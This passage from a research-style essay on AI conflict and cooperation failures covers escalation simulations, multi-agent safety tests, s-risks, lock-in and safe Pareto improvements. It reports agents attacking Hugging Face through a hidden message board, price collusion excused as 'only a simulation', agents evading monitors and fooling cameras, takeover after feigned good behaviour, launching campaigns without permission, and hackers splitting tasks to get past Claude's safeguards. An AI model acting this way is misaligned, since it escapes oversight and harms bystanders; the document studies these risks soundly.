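Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulation of nuclear crises, described earlier, suggests that greater capability hasn't removed the problem. The models reasoned carefully about what their opponents believed and intended. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way completely.

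Small changes to the rules had a large effect on behavior. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached. Testing only one version of the game would have given a misleading picture of how the model behaves.

It is therefore unclear whether these models have conflict-prone preferences. They may escalate because the game rewards winning, or because most crises in their training data escalate before they are resolved. A better test for spite would let a model give up some of its own points to harm a rival when it gained nothing else by doing so. If the model still did this after researchers varied the story, the wording and the opponent, spite would be the most likely explanation.

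A country that an AI attacks because of a badly chosen deadline is no better off than one it attacks out of spite. The distinction matters more for prevention, because changing an instruction is much easier than removing a preference that training has built in.

### Few tests involve more than one agent

The long reports that developers publish before or at a model's release contain little about how the model treats other agents. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in such reports, apart from some basic ones in Anthropic's report on Opus 5. This leaves out the report on Opus 4.8, which also covers teams of agents doing research and programming, but those tests measure how much a team can get done and show little about what its members would do to a rival.

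Tests of a single agent can miss problems that appear only when another agent is involved. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a non-profit that maintains safety tests, ran Opus 4.8 through 346 scenarios. A light review found only one clear case of seriously worrying behaviour that could have undermined safety measures, and in it the model was following instructions from another AI system.

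Something similar happened outside a simulation in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test, but they set up a hidden message board and used it to share methods. One of them justified continuing the attack by saying that its peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much the group changed them.

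Models may also behave differently because they can tell they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish records of real use from artificial versions of the same tasks, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. In the vending business, it often knew it was in a simulation and sometimes used this to excuse collusion. Tests could therefore overstate bad behaviour, if a model colludes because it thinks no real customers will suffer, or understate it, if a model behaves well because it suspects someone is checking.

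Training agents to be more cooperative can create risks of its own. OpenAI believes that training its agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, which helped the attack on Hugging Face spread. Anderson expects that competitive training, by contrast, could produce agents that exploit others and seek power over them. Rewarding each agent in a team for its apparent contribution might lead agents to claim false credit or hide their work from one another.

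He argues that adding another AI to watch for bad behaviour may not be enough, because agents will learn to hide any bad behaviour that still earns them a high reward. He also worries that an agent trained to resist manipulation by other agents could become too attached to its current goal, which would make it harder for people to correct.

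## Why the losses could be large and last for a very long time

The total cost of a cooperation failure depends on whether the harm happens once, could happen at any time, or never stops.

### A single event, a recurring risk and a permanent drain

Imagine a civilisation that could last for 1,000 periods, each worth 1 if nothing goes wrong.

In a simple model, a civilisation lasts for 1,000 periods of equal value. A war halves its output, which then recovers at a steady pace over 20 periods. The civilisation loses about 5 periods' worth of value, or 0.5 per cent of the total. That is terrible for the people who live through it, but small compared with the value of everything that follows. If the war instead permanently destroyed 10 per cent of the civilisation's resources, every later period would be worth 10 per cent less.

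Rivals who stay at peace may still be able to destroy each other. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent in each of 1,000 periods, the chance of surviving them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. On average, the civilisation would have about 632 good periods, 37 per cent fewer than it would have without the risk.

Rivals could also avoid war for ever but always spend 5 per cent of their resources on arms or threats. If value is proportional to the remaining resources, this reduces all future value by 5 per cent. Over 1,000 periods, the loss is ten times as large as the loss from the war from which the civilisation recovers.

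| Pattern of loss | Average loss over 1,000 periods | Average loss over 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| A war at the start, then full recovery | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| A war at the start that destroys 10% of resources for good | 10% | 10% |
| A 0.1% risk of ruin in every period | 37% | 90% |
| A standing 5% spent on arms or threats | 5% | 5% |

The recurring risk does the most damage over long spans only if it persists. Halving it once, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent per period, would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 periods to 61 per cent, but the chance of surviving 10,000 would still be below 1 per cent. If the risk instead halved every 100 periods, the civilisation would have about an 82 per cent chance of never being ruined.

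Permanent military spending can also cause a war, because a country may prefer fighting once to paying for deterrence forever, as in Powell's model of an endless arms race.

These calculations weight every period equally. If each period instead counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the loss from the recurring risk is at most about 9 per cent, however long the future is, and the loss from the drain is still 5 per cent. The case for worrying about very distant losses therefore depends on the ethical assumption that harm matters just as much when it happens far in the future.

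### More to lose and more ways to destroy it

Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the actors become more capable, partly because they will have more to fight over. Countries A and B waste 20 when they fight over land worth 100. If the prize and the costs of war were both a thousand times larger, they would have the same reasons to fight but would waste 20,000.

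More capable actors may also be able to destroy a larger share of what they have. A medieval war could ruin a province, but a war with nuclear or biological weapons could ruin both sides and many countries that took no part.

### What could make a loss permanent

Most conflicts eventually end because the people sustaining them die, lose power or change their minds. Many people therefore expect the effects of anything we do now, short of human extinction, to fade over thousands of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove much of what has made history so changeable.

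Binding commitments are the most direct way for a bargaining mistake to become a permanent loss. In the earlier example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource, and the resulting conflict leaves each with only 20 per cent of its value. A government could drop such a demand after a few bad years, but a successor AI built only to enforce it might never do so, and 60 per cent of the resource's value would then be lost in every period.

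MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. That power would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, give it control over military and police robots, and store copies of it in several places. As the AGI learned and changed, the original version could check that the newer one still had the same goals. He compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

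Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. The method that might make a war endless could therefore also make a peace last, whether its terms were good or terrible.

Rulers might not need such an AGI. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could live forever as a digital mind and fill the army and police with copies of himself. Future rulers could also design digital beings to support the regime, so that nobody would want to rebel.

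Resources could also stay in the same hands for a very long time. According to MacAskill, sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If a star system were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrived first could keep it. This would discourage later wars of conquest but make the first scramble for territory far more valuable to win. Each party would have reason to rush, even if all preferred an orderly division.

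The decisive moment could come before anyone can control the distant future. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects of this kind, and guesses that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century. These are personal judgements, and the technology he describes doesn't exist yet. An AGI that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to survive every attack and handle situations its designers never imagined. The original version could check its successor's goals but might not understand the successor's world. A loss could still be enormous without lasting forever, since a 5 per cent drain over 10,000 years would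 add up to 500 years' worth of value.

Avoiding permanent agreements until we know more is an obvious precaution, but it could rule out some of the agreements most likely to prevent a war. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, two countries with equal chances of building superintelligence first might both promise to share its benefits. Once one country had built it, that country would have little reason to agree.

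### Suffering on an enormous scale

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies conflict between AI systems because it could lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that causes "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, meaning amounts that are large even compared with all other expected future suffering. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* still describes its purpose as reducing s-risks, mainly through research on conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems.

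DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several ways s-risks could arise. Suffering might be a side effect, for instance if a civilisation ran detailed simulations for research and the simulated creatures could feel pain. It might occur naturally, among animals on other planets that nobody helps. Or somebody might cause it deliberately, out of cruelty, for revenge or as a tactic.

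In a conflict, even an AI that is indifferent to suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it to pressure a rival that does care, and might then carry out the threat.

How large the losses could be depends largely on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. DiGiovanni cites factory farming as a smaller precedent for technology multiplying suffering. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion by 2020. Few people wanted the animals to suffer, but they wanted cheap food and industrial methods supplied it.

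The argument for prioritizing s-risks has three premises. The first is that future beings matter and we can predictably help them. The second is that preventing intense suffering is among our most important duties. The third is that the best way to do so is to prevent the worst outcomes, rather than remove the suffering an ordinary future would contain.

People can accept the second premise without thinking that preventing suffering always takes priority. Some believe that it does, and that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. Others give suffering extra weight, or think it is wrong to create miserable lives but not wrong to refrain from creating happy ones. Those who weigh suffering and happiness equally can still regard s-risks as terrible, but their priorities will depend much more on how likely s-risks are.

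80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that benefit society, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. Suppose a happy future is worth 100, an empty one is worth 0, and a future with as much suffering as the happy one has happiness is worth −100. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 1. If the same effort could lower the risk of the terrible future by only 0.01 percentage points, leaving an empty one in its place, that would be worth 0.01. Someone would have to give suffering 100 times as much weight as happiness to consider the two projects equally good.

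S-risks may be easier to reduce, which would change the comparison. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people work on them explicitly, so some of the best opportunities could still be open. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* adds that almost every ethical view values reducing s-risks, all else being equal. People mostly disagree about how much else to give up for it.

### Trade between value systems, and threats that could cancel it

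People who don't put suffering first also have reason to worry about threats. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how the future could be nearly as good as possible if people never agree about what is good. They think the most promising route is trade between groups with different values.

Suppose two equally powerful groups are dividing 1,000 galaxies. One wants flourishing human communities in the Milky Way and doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. The other wants as many happy beings as possible, wherever they live. If they split every galaxy in half, each gets half of what it wants. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other 999 galaxies, the first gets everything it wants and the second gets 99.9 per cent.

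Advanced AI could make such deals easier to find, negotiate and enforce. But trade does much less for groups that value twice the resources twice as much, however much they already have. If two such groups wanted every galaxy for incompatible purposes, neither could get much more than half of what it wanted. They would gain more if the same galaxies could serve both purposes. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that has both.

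The argument also assumes that some people with power will come to hold the right values and act on them. Readers who doubt that any values are objectively right can take "the right values" to mean the ones they would hold after careful reflection.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

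*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives an example in which 1 per cent of all resources go to carrying out threats. If harm and benefit count equally, the future loses only 2 per cent of its value, half because those resources do no good and half because they do harm. If harm counts 100 times as much as benefit, the future's total value is negative.

| Weight of harm compared with benefit | Value left if 1% of resources go to carried-out threats | Share of resources that would cancel all the value |
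|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | −1% | 1% |

In draft work, MacAskill puts the weight between 4 and 10. On that estimate, between 9 and 20 per cent of all resources would have to go to carrying out threats to cancel the future's value, which seems like a lot. But the table assumes that the same resources could do equal amounts of harm or good. If they could produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, a weight of 10 would have the same effect as a weight of 100.

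The danger also depends on whether there is an upper limit to how good the future can be. On some views, a large and happy civilisation is already close to that limit, so trade could easily satisfy people who hold them. But if there is no limit to how bad things can get, even a civilisation that had reached the upper limit could still get worse indefinitely. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most of the ethical views they consider are sensitive to carried-out threats, and that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort.

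They don't estimate what share of resources threats would use, and say they haven't studied the issue closely. The share might be close to zero if extortionists could predict who would give in. Even then, extortion could move resources away from people with good values, who are probably less willing to make threats.

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if we survive, will be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best we could achieve. That estimate excludes s-risks, so it doesn't show how much threats might subtract.

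### Rivals that have learned to coexist

Rivals with opposed goals have often settled into stable coexistence. People and jellyfish can harm each other but mostly keep apart. Criminal gangs divide up territory because a fight to the finish would do them too much damage, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. Greater capability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or trade with one. If this argument is right, we have no particular reason to expect powerful AI systems to behave differently.

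History shows that opposed goals needn't lead to war, but it is much weaker evidence that long-term losses would be small. If the yearly chance of nuclear war during the Cold War had been 1 per cent, the superpowers would still have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one for 40 years, but almost no chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years. Even without a nuclear war, they kept losing resources to heavy spending on weapons.

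Counting peaceful relationships between species is also a misleading way to judge the risk of conflict between AIs, because most species have little to do with each other. People's indifference to plankton is no evidence of how two AIs that want the same resource would treat each other. And indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species. Greater capability makes both destruction and cooperation easier, but these effects don't necessarily cancel out.

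### Higher stakes as a reason for peace

One objection is that both sides have more reason to avoid a war if it would be more destructive. The game of Chicken supports this objection, since drivers crash much less often when a crash would be worse for them. If each driver's payoff from a crash drops from 0 to −10, their combined average loss from crashes falls from 1.5 to about 0.18.

With private information, a higher cost of war does not always make war less likely. In the earlier example, raising A's cost from 10 to 30 made A more careful about demanding 90 rather than 70. But if A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to have the high cost, A demands 90 whether its own cost is 10 or 30. The chance of war stays at 30 per cent, while the average loss doubles from 6 to 12.

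The objection also assumes that the costs of war grow faster than the prize. If both grow at the same rate, A faces the same choice as before with larger numbers, and the chance of war doesn't change. And the parties may care only about their own losses, so two AI systems might fight a war that does them little damage but is a catastrophe for human bystanders.

DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems would have a reason to avoid conflict, but notes that human leaders have had that reason too. Higher stakes probably make some wars less likely, but they don't remove the problems of private information and incompatible commitments.

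### Forecasts over very long spans

Clifton himself now doubts that work on s-risks can reliably help. He stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether trying to reduce s-risks would lower or raise total suffering. The Center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but thought the work should continue, as did the board.

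Being clueless about whether a project would do more good than harm on average is worse than being unsure whether it will succeed. Suppose a project adds 100 units of value if it succeeds and subtracts 100 if it backfires. With a 60 per cent chance of success, it is worth 20 on average, so it is a good bet despite the uncertainty. But if we can't tell whether the chance is 45 or 55 per cent, we can't tell whether the project is worth −10 or 10. Research on verifying threats, for example, could backfire by doing harm if it stopped halfway.

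*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper by Clifton and three colleagues, suggests leaving out the consequences we are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Overview*, this approach favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future.

DiGiovanni's guide offers a partial answer. If the world could soon enter one of several very long-lasting states, we would only have to predict which state our actions made more likely, not every later event. Stopping two AIs from binding their successors to incompatible demands might be one such case. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are more prone to s-risks.

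This answer works only if MacAskill is right that some outcomes could soon become fixed. If nothing does, the losses are also less likely to last. The objection is therefore strongest against detailed plans for improving the distant future. It is much weaker against preventing a war between AI-enabled states in the next few decades, because that would be worth doing for the sake of people already alive.

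## How these failures differ from the danger of a single misaligned system

The best-known account of an AI catastrophe involves one system and no bargaining. Developers build an AI far more capable than any person, but its goal isn't quite what they wanted. Whatever its goal, the AI can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. It may therefore behave well while people can still stop it, then take control once they can't. It then pursues its goal using resources that people need to survive, so they die even if it doesn't hate them.

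Nick Bostrom developed this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a stark version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes one of that book's central arguments. Carlsmith has also sketched how developers might control the motivations and options of powerful systems well enough to use their work.

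A single misaligned AI might be catastrophic without being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that people need a narrow range of air, temperature and food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. An unstoppable AI that transformed the Earth would probably make it unlivable for people unless someone had taken great care to prevent this. Such an AI might be unstoppable merely because it copied itself very fast, as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal.

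### Where the two dangers differ

| | A single misaligned system | A cooperation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | In the system's goals | Between the parties, perhaps with no one party to blame |
| Must anyone's goals be wrong? | Yes | No |
| Does it need agent-like AI? | The usual argument assumes so | No, people with powerful tools are enough |
| Who gets what they want? | The AI | Nobody does as well as they could have |
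| Typical outcome | Extinction or permanent loss of control | War, permanent arms spending or carried-out threats |
| Which tests could reveal it? | Tests of the system alone | Tests of several systems together |

A successful takeover is a disaster for people, but it is efficient in the technical sense because the AI would not prefer any other outcome. The settlement in which one country gets all of the disputed land is efficient for the same reason. The two dangers can also overlap. The war between people and AI that Goldstein describes begins with conflicting goals, and it is also a cooperation failure if there was a settlement that both sides preferred to fighting.

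Blame is harder to assign when several systems are involved. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group runs an AI that manages other people's machine-learning projects, and the AI lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The AI finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, although neither group built an unstoppable system. Hammond and colleagues note that there is little case law on what developers and users should expect an AI agent to do, and that it may be unclear how to divide responsibility among several agents even if each has a known owner.

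### Many people and many AI systems

Critch and Krueger classify situations by how many people or institutions give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. Most safety research up to 2020 dealt with one of each. They doubt this would last. Once someone can direct a powerful AI, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own.

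Critch and Krueger give some evidence that people might manage this by ordinary diplomacy. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The "flash crash" of May 2010, which competing firms' trading programs helped to cause, is evidence against this. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent powerful AI will follow, and recommend preparing for the worse one.

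The speed difference between these cases seems important. Ozone damage built up over years, which gave governments time to negotiate, while the crash was over in minutes. Critch and Krueger compare the spread of powerful, obedient AI to half of humanity suddenly thinking a thousand times faster. Diplomacy would speed up, but so would pollution and attempts to seize power.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

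An AI that is safe on its own can still be part of an unsafe group. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for a human manager to decide. The manager knows what the campaigns are worth but sometimes makes mistakes.

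The agents want the same thing, since both get whatever the firm earns. But each thinks its own campaign will probably make money and the other's will probably lose money. If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent prefers waiting for the manager (expected payoff 0.49) to launching (0.48). The table shows what each expects when both campaigns are possible. It leaves out scrapping a campaign, which is always worse.

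| Expected payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching, because the manager might otherwise approve only agent 2's campaign. Agent 2 then does better by launching too. Their expected payoffs end up at −0.10 and 0.10, when they could have been 0.39 and 0.40. This is a small cooperation failure between two agents that each accept human control when alone.

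The problem disappears if running both campaigns is worth exactly the sum of what each is worth separately, because agents that wait when alone will then also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues found that under most other ways of combining the two values, the same agents could fail to do so. But their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate, and agent 1 gains only 0.02 by launching first, so a little communication might restore human control.

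*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a starker proof by constructing agents that never run a dangerous program on any input when they work alone, but run one when paired with a matching partner. Testing either agent by itself would not reveal the danger.

Experiments with language models also support this. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethical conduct. Teams were better at meeting the business goals but acted less ethically. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a seven-point scale, or 2.27 points higher excluding cases in which a model refused the task. In a simulated consultancy, agents that objected to a proposal stopped receiving emails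 about it, and the others finished it without them.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of nine Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

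Much of the gap came from agents leaving safety to somebody else. Each agent wrote one part of the program, and often nobody checked what the whole program did to patients. Agents that noticed a problem were more likely than an agent working alone to ignore it or explain it away. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help, but a written safety specification did when the team also had one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the authority to change anyone's code.

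More capable models didn't consistently have a larger or smaller gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on one task and the smallest on another, so a developer can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent.

These teams had a single employer and a shared goal, so the results are weak evidence of how often rival AI systems would fight. The remedy may also be much harder to apply between rivals. A company can put one agent in charge of safety, but two hostile governments have nobody they would both trust to rewrite their AI systems' code.

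*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can push whole populations of aligned agents into stable misaligned states. People can also exploit the fact that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Anderson describes a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers got past the company's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents.

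Testing systems together would reveal some of these problems, but rival developers would have to give each other access to products they want to keep secret. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could arrange such tests through their AI safety institutes.

### How obedient systems could start an unwanted war

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) examines how such systems could still start a war that their operators would have opposed. A war counts as unwanted if the operators, after careful thought, would not have endorsed it when they first deployed the AI, even if they approve it later.

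For these failures to happen, the AI must either lack a skill it needs for cooperation or misunderstand what its operators want from a negotiation, and checking with the operators must fail to prevent the mistake.

A missing skill could cause harm long after anyone could correct it. In a hypothetical case, country A's AI chooses a design for its successor that works well but that no outsider can inspect. A's leaders approve it because nobody thinks about future negotiations. A year later, country B attacks first because it can't verify A's promise not to attack. A's AI had correctly identified that its leaders wanted peace, but the design it chose left them unable to prove this to B.

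Misunderstanding what people want can be just as harmful. People who bargain often assume that anything good for the other side must be bad for them, so they overlook deals that would suit both. An AI that learned from watching them might mistake this error for a real preference. In the dispute over land worth 100, A's leaders would accept any share above 50. If their AI concluded that they would rather fight than take less than 60, it would reject an offer of 58 that they would have accepted.

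An AI that is unsure should ask its operators before doing anything irreversible, which would probably prevent many such wars. But an attack might cut it off from them, or a crisis might leave no time for an answer. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems serving people with conflicting aims would act too quickly for any existing human process to settle the conflicts. Operators could also give the wrong answer if months of the AI's advice had distorted their judgement.

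If an AI misjudged one serious dispute in ten, and consultation caught nine mistakes out of ten, one dispute in a hundred would lead to an unwanted war. Over a hundred disputes, the chance of at least one such war would be about 63 per cent. This estimate may be too hopeful, since a sudden crisis makes mistakes more likely and leaves less time to consult. If consultation caught only half the mistakes, one dispute in 20 would end in war.

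Intent alignment does nothing, of course, to prevent wars that operators want.

### Making misaligned systems less prone to conflict

Developers might be able to make AI systems less likely to fight even if they can't align them. It's very hard to predict exactly which goals a misaligned AI will acquire, but it may be much easier to tell whether its training rewards harming others, as it did for the agents that learned to sabotage rivals to win a ranking.

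Clifton and colleagues imagine two AI systems that each guard a vault and report on whether the contents are safe. The overseers keep whichever system they approve of more, so each system gains by making the other look bad. One might learn to tell people what they want to hear, and the other might learn to fool the cameras. Either could also come to want its rival to fail. Judging each system separately would remove this reason for hostility, even if both systems remained dishonest.

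As a rough parallel, someone watching human evolution might have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm each other, though not everything that people would come to care about.

The change has to come early in training. Once an AI understands that it is in training, it may behave well only to protect the goals it already has, and rewards may then do little to change them. This argument is theoretical, and Clifton and colleagues recommend experiments to test it. The earlier case of Claude Opus 4.8 modestly supports it, since that model did not receive its predecessor's business training and fixed prices less often than its predecessor did.

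Less hostile AI systems could still wipe out humanity. The main hope is that they would be less likely to fight in ways that cause something even worse, such as suffering on an enormous scale.

### Whether alignment should come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants developers to stop building AI until they have solved alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the institute's 2026 statement as an example of treating alignment as a problem that people can solve once and for all.

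The case for putting alignment first is strong if misalignment is likely. Two misaligned AI systems that bargained perfectly might divide the Earth between them, so better bargaining would not save anyone. A commenter on *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* thinks Yudkowsky sees the problems that come after alignment as mostly a distraction, but says that many people surveyed at AI safety organisations see the danger as spread over many scenarios.

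How much attention each danger deserves depends on how likely it is. In the table, whose figures are only illustrative, conflict has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if misalignment doesn't cause one first.

| Chance of a catastrophe from misalignment | Chance of avoiding both dangers | After halving the risk of misalignment | After halving the risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 76.5% | 66.5% |
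| 5% | 85.5% | 87.75% | 90.25% |

If the risk of misalignment is 30 per cent, halving it does almost four times as much good as halving the risk of conflict. If it is 5 per cent, halving the risk of conflict does about twice as much good as halving the risk of misalignment. Progress on alignment therefore makes work on conflict more valuable. The table doesn't account for how hard each risk is to reduce, and it assumes that all catastrophes are equally bad. People who think a war in which threats are carried out would be worse than extinction have a reason to work on conflict even when misalignment is much more likely.

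Großmann replies to the institute that aligned systems can form harmful groups, and that even a well-behaved group can do damage once it faces competition and changing incentives. The experiments with AI teams support the first point. He also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation, but the case for working on conflict doesn't depend on that claim.

### Leaving bargaining to AI assistants

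If developers build aligned AI, it could study bargaining much faster than people can. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects every major power to have superhuman advice. Good advisers would warn their leaders that treating the situation as a fight to the finish would end in disaster, and would point out any cooperative alternative.

Whether this is enough depends on the game. In the earlier race between two companies, a 40 per cent risk of disaster created a Stag Hunt. Excellent advisers could help a lot there by showing each company that the other would also prefer to be careful. With a 10 per cent risk, rushing was better whatever the rival did, so two honest advisers might both recommend it. To avoid that outcome, they would also have to design a binding agreement and find a way to enforce it.

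Clifton and colleagues accept much of this objection. They would let future AI assistants handle the questions that can wait, and concentrate on how to use those assistants safely. One aim would be to write a manual for operators on how to train AI systems to avoid cooperation failures. It might list some kinds of reasoning to forbid altogether.

Some decisions can't wait for better AI assistants, because an AI might bind itself to a reckless demand, or its operators might choose a design nobody can inspect, before any system is good enough to warn them. AI systems could also become misaligned before they can help with this research. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to try to settle the whole theory of bargaining now, but only a weak reason to put off studying how today's training affects the way agents treat their rivals.

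### One dominant actor or several

There may seem little point in preparing for rivalry if one AI or one country will soon dominate the others. Researchers call this outcome unipolar. It is more likely if AI abilities jump suddenly, because the leader could get far ahead before anyone caught up. Slower progress favours a multipolar world, with several powerful actors. Critch and Krueger argue that others will soon copy a powerful system, which would also favour a multipolar world unless the leader can stop them.

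A dominant actor would have no equal left to fight, but the attempt to become dominant could itself cause a war. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that, if progress is fairly slow, the first AGI would probably have to hack rival projects and then watch for new ones. Such an attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war.

Suppose a bid for dominance carries a 20 per cent risk of a ruinous war, after which the danger is over. The alternative is to live with rivals at the 0.1 per cent risk of ruin per period from the earlier example. Over 100 periods, coexistence is safer, with a total risk of about 10 per cent, but it becomes more dangerous after about 223 periods. The case for dominance therefore depends on the rivalry staying dangerous for a very long time. It would be much weaker if the rivals could steadily make coexistence safer.

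This comparison covers only war between rivals. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that AI which always tries to do what its operators want would also create catastrophic risks, mainly because of the power it would give them. If a dictator with an army of obedient AI won, no rival would be left to offer anyone refuge.

Dominance might not end the struggle for control. Critch and Krueger point out that the creators of a powerful system may never have discussed how to use it, and could split once they saw how much was at stake. A single company might then contain several factions, each wanting the AI to obey it.

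Rivals could instead share one AI that acts for all of them. Hammond and colleagues note that this would replace the problem of getting several systems to cooperate with the problem of making one system respect everyone's values. The parties would still have to agree on how much weight each gets, and the most powerful could refuse to join unless the AI favoured them.

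## Limiting the damage: safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Even capable AI systems may sometimes fail to reach a deal, so we should look for ways to make failure less destructive. Armies occasionally did this by each sending one champion to fight in place of everyone else. Both sides kept their claims, and far fewer people died, as long as the losers accepted the result.

The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a precedent for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. An ordinary Pareto improvement also leaves nobody worse off, but only compared with one particular outcome, so the parties first have to agree on what would otherwise have happened. In the earlier game of Chicken, a coin toss to decide who swerves is worth 2.5 to each driver. But if each is sure that the other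 will swerve, each expects 4 and turns it down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that drivers might claim to expect this even when they don't, to get a better deal.

### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) gave the first formal account in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can either send an army to demand the desert or have it only guard existing borders.

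| Payoffs (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can agree on two instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, so a country that wants the desert sends only its leader to demand it. Each commission must also treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war (−3), perhaps because its pay depends on doing so. Such a clash is harmless to the countries themselves and worth 1 to each.

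The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have sent the army. The countries' results are also the same, except that they get 1 where they would have got −3. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise either country could invade an unarmed neighbour.

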